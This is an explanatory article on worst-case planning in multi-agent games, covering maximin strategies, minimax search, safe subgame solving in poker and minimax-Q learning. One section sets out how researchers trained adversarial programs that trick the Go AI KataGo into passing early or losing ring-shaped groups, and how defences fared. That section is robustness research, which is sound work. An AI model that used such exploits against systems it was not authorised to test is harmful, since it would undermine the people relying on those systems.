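# Planning for the Worst in Multi-Agent Settings: Safe Strategies and What They Cost

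## What does it mean for an agent to plan safely against others?

Worst-case planning is a way of choosing what to do when the result depends partly on others. The planner assumes the others will do whatever hurts it most, works out the worst result each of its plans could have, and picks the plan whose worst result is best. The method comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, and John von Neumann proved its founding theorem in 1928. Programs for chess, Go and poker rely on it, as do some planners for robots and vehicles.

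The method appeals because an agent (a person, a program or a robot that chooses actions to reach some goal) seldom knows much about the others around it. In *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, Zhu and Lin (2025) start from a self-driving car that must reach its destination on roads full of other cars, driven by people or by other companies' software. The car may know little about how they will behave. It can learn by watching them, but it has to act before it has learned much, and what it learns may be wrong. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2002) wanted to find an agent an action that secures some expected payoff "without relying on other agents' rationality". One of his main examples was a computer network, where other machines can fail and a plan that works only if everybody else plays their part can leave its owner with very little.

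### Games, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, a *game* has players, a set of choices for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a number, the *payoff*, for every combination of choices. Rock-paper-scissors has two players with three choices each, and the payoff is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. When chance is involved, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

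A *pure strategy* always makes the same choice, such as playing rock every time. A *mixed strategy* chooses at random with fixed probabilities, such as rolling a die and playing rock on 1 or 2, paper on 3 or 4, and scissors on 5 or 6. Following the right probabilities can be harder than working them out. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested language models on a lopsided version of matching pennies, a guessing game with two choices, and found models that reasoned their way to the correct mix but did not follow it.

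In a *zero-sum game*, such as rock-paper-scissors, what one side wins the other loses. In a *general-sum game*, interests can partly coincide. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can swerve or go straight. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) gives the game these payoffs. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but both want to avoid the crash.

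A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other players. Against a driver who is certain to go straight, the best response is to swerve. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. In Chicken, one driver swerving while the other goes straight is an equilibrium, because the swerver would drop from −1 to −10 by going straight and the other driver would drop from 1 to 0 by swerving. The same outcome with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, so playing an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee safety. If each driver plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go straight and get −10.

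An agent that wants protection can look instead at its *security level*, the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Written out, with *s* for the agent's own mixed strategy, *t* for the others' strategies and *u* for the agent's expected payoff:

security level = max over *s* of ( min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*) )

A strategy that attains this level is a *maximin strategy*, or worst-case strategy. In Chicken, the maximin strategy is to swerve every time, which gives a security level of −1. Against a driver who goes straight, going straight with probability *x* gives an expected payoff of −1 − 9*x*, so any chance of going straight lowers the worst-case payoff.

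Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that an agent needs to know only its own payoffs to find a maximin strategy. They also warn against reading the security level as a forecast, because it is the least the agent can guarantee itself and the agent often gets more. For example, a driver who always swerves has a security level of −1 but gets 0 whenever the other driver swerves too.

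### A worked example: rock-paper-scissors

Two-player zero-sum games are simpler because whatever harms the agent most also benefits its opponent most. Planning for the worst case and planning for a rational opponent therefore lead to the same strategies. By von Neumann's theorem, a player's maximin strategies are its equilibrium strategies, and its security level equals its equilibrium payoff, which is called the *value of the game*. A planner can find these strategies with linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

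With pure strategies, an agent can plan safely by finding the worst result of each move and choosing the move whose worst result is least bad (LaValle 2020, *Deterministic Strategies*). In rock-paper-scissors, the best guarantee is −1 because every move can lose.

The agent can guarantee more by choosing its move at random. Suppose it plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Its average payoff is *p* − *s* against rock, *s* − *r* against paper and *r* − *p* against scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is negative, and an opponent can play the corresponding move. All three are zero only when *r* = *p* = *s*, so the only maximin strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3. This strategy earns 0 on average against any opponent, and 0 is the value of the game.

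*Observer, Not Player* (2025), a study of language models as observers of rock-paper-scissors, includes a stock opponent called "Rock Biased" that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this opponent, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. The uniform mix still averages 0.

| Agent's strategy | Against the rock-biased player | Against a player who always plays rock | Worst case |
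|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 | −1 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 | −1 |

The last column shows the risk. An opponent who notices the repeated paper can switch to scissors and win 1 per round, so one round after the switch cancels the gains from four rounds before it.

The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more than the game's value an ideal opponent could win against it, which is 0 for the uniform mix and 1 for always playing paper. The *best-response gain* applies the same arithmetic to a particular opponent's strategy. It is how much more than the game's value the agent could win from that opponent, which is 0.25 for the rock-biased player and 1 for somebody who always plays rock. It therefore measures the weakness of the opponent's play rather than the agent's own. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated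 Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023) similarly grades programs by how much they win from a population of bots and how much the most successful of those bots wins from them.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Writers on games and writers on robots both speak of safe strategies, and they mean different things by it.

In the literature on games, a safe strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff. Under the definition Ganzfried uses, a strategy for a two-player zero-sum game is safe if its expected payoff is at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee holds only on average. Choosing uniformly at random in rock-paper-scissors is safe, but it loses a third of rounds on average. Over a match of 100 rounds, its total will usually be within about eight points of zero, and it will finish behind in nearly half of such matches. This variation hardly matters for a program that plays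 thousands of hands of poker.

In robotics, safety more often means a hard rule that some event must never happen. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a minimum distance that the robot must keep at every time step. Zhu and Lin's safe-agent, a route planner, follows such a rule by rejecting every move that another agent could turn into a collision, however unlikely the collision is.

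In Chicken, a floor on expected payoff can allow crashes that a no-collision rule would forbid. Suppose a designer sets the floor at −2. The car may then go straight one time in nine, because its expected payoff against a driver who always goes straight is exactly −2. Against that driver, it would crash in one of every nine meetings. The no-collision rule has a different problem, which is that an agent can obey it and never reach its destination. A safe-agent, for example, can wait forever behind another agent that has stopped on its only shortest route.

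A designer can combine the two by assigning the event a penalty. Zhu and Lin give most of their planners a finite penalty for collisions, so a small enough risk may be worth taking, but they give the safe-agent an infinite one. Any strategy that leaves some chance of a collision then has an infinitely bad expected payoff, so a floor on expected payoff rules out every such strategy.

Engineers also work with requirements between these extremes. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels. The strictest requires the robot to satisfy the constraint at every step. The second requires it to satisfy the constraint with at least a stated probability. The weakest only encourages compliance, for instance through a penalty for violations or a cap on their expected total cost over a run. Such a cap limits only the average, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes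 that meeting it does not make any individual run safe. A fleet allowed an average of 0.01 collisions per trip can still crash once every hundred trips.

"Safe" can mean different things in this field, so it helps to check what the word covers in each case. For example, a poker program with a perfect guarantee can still lose a particular match, and a robot that has never touched anyone may still be doing its job very badly.

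### Two costs of caution

One drawback of playing safely is that the agent wins less against weak opponents. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that earns only the game's value gives up all the extra profit a best response would earn. That extra profit is 0.25 per round against the rock-biased player and a full point per round against someone who always plays rock.

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) contains an accidental example of this. Language models from 2023, including Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral, played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. All the models but Mixtral fell short of the best possible result by 0.86 to 1.02 per round, roughly what an even mix of the three moves would give up. Mixtral fell short by 0.54, and a simple learning program that kept a table of past results by only 0.08. When asked to predict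 the opponent's next move, the language models were right 92 to 97 per cent of the time, but they made little use of the prediction in choosing their own. Nobody had told them to be cautious, so the experiment doesn't test whether caution is wise, but it does measure how much even mixing gives up against an opponent this weak.

The obvious remedy is to estimate how the other agent plays, using an *opponent model*, and play a best response to that estimate. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, note that equilibrium play is too conservative against opponents of limited skill, while a best response to an estimate is vulnerable to errors in the estimate and comes with no guarantee. McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, add that many modelling methods could do arbitrarily badly against an opponent the agent cannot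 model successfully. For example, always playing paper is the best response to the rock-biased player, but it loses badly if that player was only pretending to favor rock.

The other drawback of a safe strategy is lost cooperation with friendly or indifferent others, which arises only in general-sum games. For example, two drivers meet on a road in a country with no traffic rules. Each gets 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they choose different sides. The maximin strategy is to toss a coin, which guarantees an expected 0.5. Two drivers who both toss coins match only half the time, although each would get 1 if both kept right. A driver who tosses a coin still averages 0.5 even when the other driver always keeps right.

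The coin-tosser is wrong to plan for another driver who tries to mismatch it, because that driver would spoil its own journey too and has no reason to do so. Ganzfried points out more generally that a maximin strategy prepares for opponents who minimise the agent's payoff even when this is against their own interest, and he expects it to play far too conservatively outside two-player zero-sum games. On the road without rules, caution also leaves both drivers worse off, whereas a cautious poker player who declines to exploit a weak opponent leaves that opponent with the money.

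How often this happens depends on the game. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a three-move game in which two maximin players average 6.125 each, while two players using its only Nash equilibrium strategies average 5.75.

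## How does a planner compute a worst-case strategy, and what does it guarantee?

A planner's method depends mostly on what each player knows when it moves. Chess players see the whole board. In rock-paper-scissors, neither player sees the other's choice before making its own, and in poker, each player holds cards that the other cannot see. In all of these games, the planner looks for a strategy that attains its security level.

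### Taking turns: minimax search

When players take turns and hide nothing, a planner can draw the game as a tree, with a node for every position and a branch for every legal move. *Minimax search* starts from the finished games, whose payoffs are known, and works backwards to give every position a value. A position where the agent moves is worth the highest value among the positions it can move to, and a position where the opponent moves is worth the lowest. The value of the starting position is the security level, and the planner now has, for each of its turns, a move that guarantees at least that payoff.

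Suppose the agent picks Top or Bottom, and the opponent sees the choice and answers Left or Right. Top gives the agent 3 after Left and −1 after Right. Bottom gives −2 after Left and 1 after Right. The opponent will answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left, so Top is worth −1 and Bottom is worth −2, and the agent plays Top. Tossing a coin would not help, because the opponent replies after seeing how the coin landed.

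Chess and Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, are too large to search completely. Programs therefore look some way ahead and estimate the value of the positions where they stop. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) recounts that Alan Turing and David Champernowne did this in 1948 with Turochamp, a chess program that scored positions with a hand-written formula. Modern Go programs estimate values with a neural network and use Monte Carlo tree search to grow the tree one position at a time in the directions that look most promising.

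Stopping the search early weakens the guarantee because the planner then relies on estimated values. If every estimate is within some margin of the truth, the value at the top of the tree is within the same margin, since taking the highest or lowest of several numbers never enlarges the biggest error among them. The margin has to cover the worst estimate, so a program that judges nearly all positions well can still lose to an opponent that knows how to reach the positions it misjudges.

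### Moving at the same time: the linear program

Now let both players choose at the same moment, with the same payoffs to the agent:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −2 | 1 |

Always playing Top still guarantees only −1, and always playing Bottom only −2. If the agent instead plays Top with probability *p*, its average payoff is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 against Left and −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p* against Right. Raising *p* helps against Left and hurts against Right, so the lower of the two payoffs is highest where they are equal, at *p* = 3/7. Both payoffs are then 1/7.

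So randomising raises the agent's worst-case expected payoff from −1 to 1/7. Even if the opponent knows that the agent plays Top with probability 3/7, it cannot know which action the agent will choose this time.

With more moves on each side there are many lines and many crossings, and the planner hands the job to a linear program. Let *x*ᵢ be the probability of row *i* and *m*ᵢⱼ the payoff in row *i* and column *j*. The program is:

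maximise *v*, subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*m*ᵢⱼ ≥ *v* for every column *j*, with Σᵢ *x*ᵢ = 1 and every *x*ᵢ ≥ 0

Here *v* is the floor, and each constraint keeps the agent's average payoff at least *v* against one of the opponent's moves. The planner does not need constraints for mixed replies, because a mixed reply gives the agent an average of its payoffs against the individual moves, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

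Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, recall Shapley and Snow's result that every payoff matrix contains a square block whose determinant, divided by the sum of its cofactors, is the value of the game. In the example, the block is the whole matrix. Its determinant is 3 × 1 − (−1) × (−2) = 1 and its cofactors add up to 7, so the value is again 1/7.

The opponent can do the same calculation. If it plays Left with probability *q*, the agent averages 4*q* − 1 with Top and 1 − 3*q* with Bottom. Both averages are 1/7 when *q* = 2/7, so the opponent can hold the agent to an average of 1/7, the same amount the agent can guarantee.

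### The minimax theorem

With pure strategies the two figures can differ. If the agent has to show its move first, it gets −1. If the opponent has to show its move first, it picks Right, the agent answers with Bottom, and the agent gets 1. *Deterministic Strategies* gives a short argument that the agent's guaranteed minimum can never be above the maximum the opponent can hold it to. If both play their safest pure moves, the agent's payoff must be at least that minimum and at most that maximum.

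Von Neumann's *minimax theorem* closes the gap. In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, if the players may use mixed strategies, then

max over *s* of ( min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*) ) = min over *t* of ( max over *s* of *u*(*s*, *t*) )

with *s*, *t* and *u* as in the formula for the security level. The common number is the value of the game. In practical terms, an agent that plays a maximin strategy could publish its probabilities in advance and lose nothing by it.

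Attia and Oliu-Barton state a more general version, due to Sion. It requires compact (roughly, closed and bounded) strategy sets and a continuous payoff that is concave in the maximising player's strategy and convex in the other's. Mixed strategies meet these conditions because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, but pure strategies do not, because no pure strategy lies halfway between Top and Bottom.

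The guarantee for equilibrium strategies has a short proof. Let *s*\* and *t*\* form an equilibrium, and let *v* = *u*(*s*\*, *t*\*).

1. By the definition of an equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by switching from *t*\* to any other strategy *t*.
2. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent's payoff is −*u*. Step 1 therefore means that −*u*(*s*\*, *t*) ≤ −*u*(*s*\*, *t*\*).
3. Changing the signs gives *u*(*s*\*, *t*) ≥ *v* for every *t*.

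This holds even if the opponent is irrational or does not play its own half of the equilibrium. The agent also cannot gain by switching strategies, so *u*(*s*, *t*\*) ≤ *v* for every *s*, and no strategy guarantees more than *v*. All equilibria of the game therefore have the same value, and the agent can use its part of any of them. In Chicken, by contrast, two drivers who follow different equilibria can crash.

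A strategy that guarantees *v* can still lose on average, because *v* may be negative. In the example, the column player loses 1/7 per round even when it plays perfectly. Some seats at a poker table are also worse than others. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) solved a simplified two-player poker game and found that perfect play in one seat loses about 37 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. If each player plays both seats equally often, the advantage cancels out, and an agent with an equilibrium strategy for each seat averages at least zero against any opponent.

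### Games that change as they go: Shapley's backup

In many contests, two players repeatedly act at the same time, and their situation changes after each round. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) gave the standard model. The game is in one of a number of states. Both players choose an action, the agent receives a payoff from the opponent, and the game moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and both actions.

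Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, writes the equation for the value of such a game as follows:

*v*(*k*) = Val [ λ *g*(*k*, *i*, *j*) + (1 − λ) Σₖ′ *q*(*k*′ | *k*, *i*, *j*) *v*(*k*′) ]

In this equation, *k* is the current state, *i* and *j* are the two players' moves, *g* is the immediate payoff, and *q* is the probability of moving to state *k*′. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the present, though Attia and Oliu-Barton point out that it can also stand for the chance that the game ends after each stage. "Val" is the value of the matrix game with the bracketed numbers as its entries. Each state therefore becomes a matrix game whose payoffs include the value of future play, and the planner can solve it with the linear program above.

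Because the future values appear on both sides of the equation, the planner starts with any guess, solves one matrix game per state, replaces the guess with the results, and repeats. Each round, called *Shapley's backup*, multiplies the largest remaining error by at most 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the error falls to at most a hundredth of its starting size in 44 rounds.

One of Renault's examples can be described as a snowball fight. A runner wants to get home past a thrower who has one snowball. At each stage, the runner hides or runs, and the thrower waits or throws. If the runner hides and the thrower waits, the runner gets 0 and they face the same choice again. If the thrower throws while the runner hides, or waits while the runner runs, the runner is safe and gets 1 at every stage from then on. If the thrower throws while the runner runs, the runner gets 0 forever.

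With λ = 1/4, the matrix has the entries 0.75*v* and 1 in the "hide" row, and 1 and 0 in the "run" row. Its value is 1/(2 − 0.75*v*). Starting from a guess of *v* = 0, successive backups give 0.5, 0.615, 0.65 and 0.661, and converge to 2/3. The runner's best plan is to hide two times in three. Renault's general answer is 1/(1 + √λ), so a more patient runner does better. With λ = 0.01, the value is about 0.91 and the runner runs only one time in eleven.

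Shapley proved that in games with discounting, each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state, so the agent can use the same plan at every stage and does not need to remember how it got there. Mertens and Neyman proved in the early 1980s that these games also have a value without discounting, but the players then need to see the payoffs as they go along.

### Hidden information: why part of a game cannot stand alone

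Minimax search and Shapley's backup both rely on the fact that once the players have reached a position, only the rest of the game matters. Brown and Sandholm use a small game called Coin Toss to show that this can fail when information is hidden.

A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only one player, the holder, sees it. She can sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 on average if it is heads and costs her $0.50 if it is tails. Or she can play, and the other player then guesses how it landed. A right guess costs her $1 and a wrong guess earns her $1.

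The guesser should say heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. A holder with heads then averages $0.50 by playing and a holder with tails averages −$0.50, the same as each would get by selling, so the holder breaks even overall. If the selling prices were swapped, making tails the valuable side, the guesser should say heads three quarters of the time. The guesser's strategy therefore depends on the selling prices, even though the holder has chosen not to sell and the payoffs for guessing are the same.

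Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so nobody can solve it all at once. Programs usually solve a simplified version that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes, then use the result as a rough strategy for the whole game, called a *blueprint*. During play, they compute a more detailed strategy for the part of the game they have reached, called the *subgame*.

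The obvious way to do this is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe solving, and it does badly in Coin Toss. In their blueprint, the holder plays three quarters of the time when the coin is heads and half the time when it is tails, so when she plays, the coin is heads 60 per cent of the time. The guesser's best reply is always to guess heads. A holder who notices this will sell whenever the coin is heads and play whenever it is tails, for an average of $0.75.

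Safe methods let the opponent decline to enter the subgame and instead take whatever it could have won there against the blueprint. The new strategy must then leave the opponent no better off than the blueprint would, whatever hand it holds, or the opponent will enter with the hands that profit. *Resolving* only ensures that no hand gains. *Maxmargin* maximizes the smallest reduction in the opponent's winnings across all hands. Brown and Sandholm's improvement, *Reach* solving, also counts what the opponent gave up on the way to the subgame. For example, a coin holder who plays with heads could have sold the coin for $0.50, so the guesser can worry less about heads and defend better against tails.

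| Guesser's strategy in Coin Toss | Says heads | Says tails | Forfeits ($1 to the holder) | Most the holder can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0.75 |
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with Reach | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | $0.25 |
| Solution of the whole game | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | $0 |

The Reach figure assumes that selling heads is worth $0.50. "Safe" has a narrower meaning here than in Ganzfried's definition. It means that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, which may itself be highly exploitable.

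In larger poker games, the unsafe method often did well. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, a scale on which folding every hand of ordinary two-player hold'em loses 750. In one game with a coarse blueprint, unsafe solving cut exploitability from 283.7 to 65.59, while the safe method, Maxmargin with Reach, cut it only to 134.0. With a much finer blueprint for the same game, unsafe solving raised exploitability from 41.41 to 396.8, while the safe method lowered it to 18.80. The most successful versions in that test gave up some of the formal guarantee and used estimates of what the opponent would win under perfect play, and the best of them reached 8.777.

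Libratus used these techniques to beat four leading professionals by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands in January 2017. For some years, the techniques did not scale much beyond poker. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Fog of War chess is the largest game so far in which search under hidden information has worked.

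### What the guarantee depends on

The proof above used several assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

It needs exactly two players. In an equilibrium of three or more, no player gains by deviating alone, but a mistake that doesn't help the player who makes it can still move money from the agent to a third player, and two players can hurt the agent by deviating together. Step 2 also needs the players' interests to be opposed, because it goes from "the opponent cannot gain" to "the agent cannot lose". The maximin strategy still guarantees its worst-case payoff without either condition, but that payoff may be far below what an equilibrium would give.

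The guarantee also depends on the planner having an accurate model of the game. Suppose that in the matrix example the payoff for Bottom against Left is really −4 rather than −2. The agent that plays Top three times in seven now averages −1 against Left instead of 1/7. In general, if no payoff is off by more than some amount, the guaranteed average payoff falls by at most that amount.

Leaving out a legal move can do more damage. Brown and Sandholm gave one player a version of poker that lacked one bet size, three quarters of the pot. When the opponent made that bet, the player treated it as one of the bets in its version, which was the standard method at the time. An ideal opponent could win 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand against this strategy. Solving a new subgame after each unfamiliar bet reduced that to 119.1.

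Sometimes the planner has to learn the rules by sampling, for instance from a simulator that shows what tends to follow each pair of moves. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound on how many samples are enough to get within a chosen distance of equilibrium. Apart from a slowly growing factor, the bound rises with the fourth power of the game's length and the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by four and doubling the length multiplies it by sixteen.

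An approximate equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game minus the strategy's exploitability, so the guarantee is useful only if somebody can show that the exploitability is small. An accurate estimate of the game's value does not show this. Brown and Sandholm solved a simplified game 0.02 per cent the size of the full one and estimated the better seat's advantage at 35 thousandths of a big blind, close to the true 37. But an ideal opponent could win 112 thousandths per hand against the simplified strategy for the worse seat, and 21 against the one for the better seat.

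The guarantee covers only the average payoff, so the agent can fall behind even when the value of the game favours it. In the matrix example, if both sides play their best mixes, the agent gains 1/7 per round on average but is still behind after 120 rounds in roughly one match in six.

### Superhuman play without a guarantee

Go meets most of these conditions. It has two players with opposed interests, its rules are known exactly, and nothing is hidden. But programs don't have an exact solution, and experiments with the program KataGo show how much that can matter.

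The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, so one might hope that a program trained this way would be hard to exploit. They trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

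An adversary played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It started against old, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they did not use its internal weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's computing time. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

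So the researchers trained another adversary, which lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring and then surrounds it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only a move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

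An equilibrium player would win at least half its games against any opponent if the two sides alternated colours. KataGo falls far short of this against the adversary, so it is highly exploitable. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

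KataGo had been public since 2019, and many strong players used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Its years of strong results against opponents who were trying to play well had shown very little about its worst case.

The problem has been hard to fix. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions with ring-shaped groups. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved program, and its win rate rose again, to 47 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

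In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. For the first defence, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the updated KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries beat each version.

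| Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate | Positions examined per move | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (2022) | 97.3% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | 47% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | 65% | 4,096 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
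| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the adversary that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 positions per move won only 27 per cent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary from an early starting point against the program that had been through nine rounds. That adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position.

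The transformer's failure suggests that the old type of network was not the cause, though Tseng and colleagues leave open that a much deeper network would cope. They suspect self-play instead, because a program that only plays its equal may never see the odd positions that would expose its mistakes. *ResTNet* (2024) reports better results with a network that mixes the two types, which greatly reduced the ring-making adversary's success rate from an average of 70.44 per cent. But Tseng and colleagues found throughout that resisting a known adversary is much easier than resisting a new one, and they mention a mixed network that still misjudged some ring positions.

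The attackers' advantage may not last. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computing time against the retrained KataGo than against the original, and they think a lot more training of this sort might make attacks take too much computing to be practical. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a more efficient way of generating varied attacks would help the defence. The adversaries also faced a fixed program, and one that kept learning during the contest would be harder to exploit. Both teams suggest training methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium, such as counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the strongest poker programs. It replays a game many times and shifts probability towards the moves that would have done better.

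In a small poker game, researchers can compute exactly how much an ideal opponent would win. Go is too large for that, so the best adversary anyone has trained gives only a lower bound on a program's exploitability. A program that nobody has beaten may still have a weakness nobody has found.

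## How much does safe play give up against weak opponents?

Minimax search values a move by the opponent's best reply to it, and ignores how many other replies there are and how bad they are. Suppose an agent can choose between a quiet move and a trap. All ten of the opponent's replies to the quiet move lead to a draw. One reply to the trap leads to a draw, and the other nine lose the game for the opponent. The agent's worst outcome is a draw after either move, so the planner rates the moves as equal and may play whichever comes first in its list. An opponent who replies at random would lose nine times in ten after the trap and never after the quiet move.

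Setting this trap doesn't lower the agent's worst-case result, so a programmer can solve the problem by breaking ties in favour of the move that earns more against a plausible weak opponent. But if the one good reply left the agent with −0.01 instead of 0, the moves would no longer tie, and the planner would reject the trap however many opponents fell for it. In a lost position every move is worth −1, so a planner without the tie-break has no reason to prefer a move that makes the opponent's win hard to find.

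A game can also have several mixed equilibrium strategies that all guarantee its value but earn different amounts from a weak opponent. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) found the equilibrium strategy that earns the most from an opponent who plays at random. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, it earned 32.6 per cent of the best-response gain. In a version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, it earned 77.1 per cent with four cards each, 50.4 with five and 45.9 with six. To win more from that opponent in a single game, the agent has to play a strategy that an ideal opponent could exploit.

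### Soccer on a grid

An early experiment in Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) measured both sides of this trade-off in a two-player ball game on a 4-by-5 grid. On each turn, both players choose to stand still or move one square, and the moves happen in random order. If a player tries to enter the other's square, the other player ends up with the ball. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point. A defender can indefinitely block an attacker who always makes the same choice in the same position, so a good attacker has to move unpredictably.

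Littman's method, *minimax-Q*, learns the result of Shapley's backup by trial and error, without being told the rules. It keeps a table *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) of estimated future payoffs for making move *a* in position *s* while the opponent makes move *o*. After each turn it blends the old entry with what has just happened:

*Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *o*) + α [ *r* + γ *V*(*s*′) ]

Here *r* is the payoff just received, *s*′ is the new position, γ is the discount on future payoffs (0.9 in this game) and α is the learning rate, which shrinks during training. *V*(*s*′) is the value of the matrix game formed by the entries for *s*′, and the learner computes it with a linear program. Ordinary Q-learning, which this method adapts, treats the opponent as part of the environment. It doesn't record the opponent's move, and it takes *V*(*s*′) to be the highest entry for that position.

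Littman trained four players for a million steps each, using each method once against a player that moved at random and once against another learner of its own kind. He then froze all four and tested them for 100,000 steps at a time, with a one in ten chance at every step that the game ended in a draw. In the last test, each frozen player faced a challenger, a new Q-learner trained against that player. The table gives the number of decided games and the share each player won.

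| Player | Against the random player | Against a hand-built player | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3% of 6,500 | 48.1% of 4,300 | 35.0% of 4,300 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3% of 7,200 | 53.7% of 5,300 | 37.5% of 4,400 |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4% of 11,300 | 26.1% of 14,300 | 0% of 5,500 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5% of 8,600 | 76.3% of 3,300 | 0% of 1,200 |

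All four players won nearly every decided game against the random player, so the effect of caution shows only in how quickly they scored. The Q-learner trained against random play decided 11,300 games in the time that minimax-Q, with the same training, decided 6,500. Its margin of wins over losses was 74 per cent larger.

The same Q-learner lost almost three quarters of its games to the hand-built player and finished about 6,800 goals behind, while the minimax-Q players roughly broke even. The other Q-learner beat the hand-built player easily, but Littman attributes this to luck, because it had happened to learn a defence that was perfect against this opponent.

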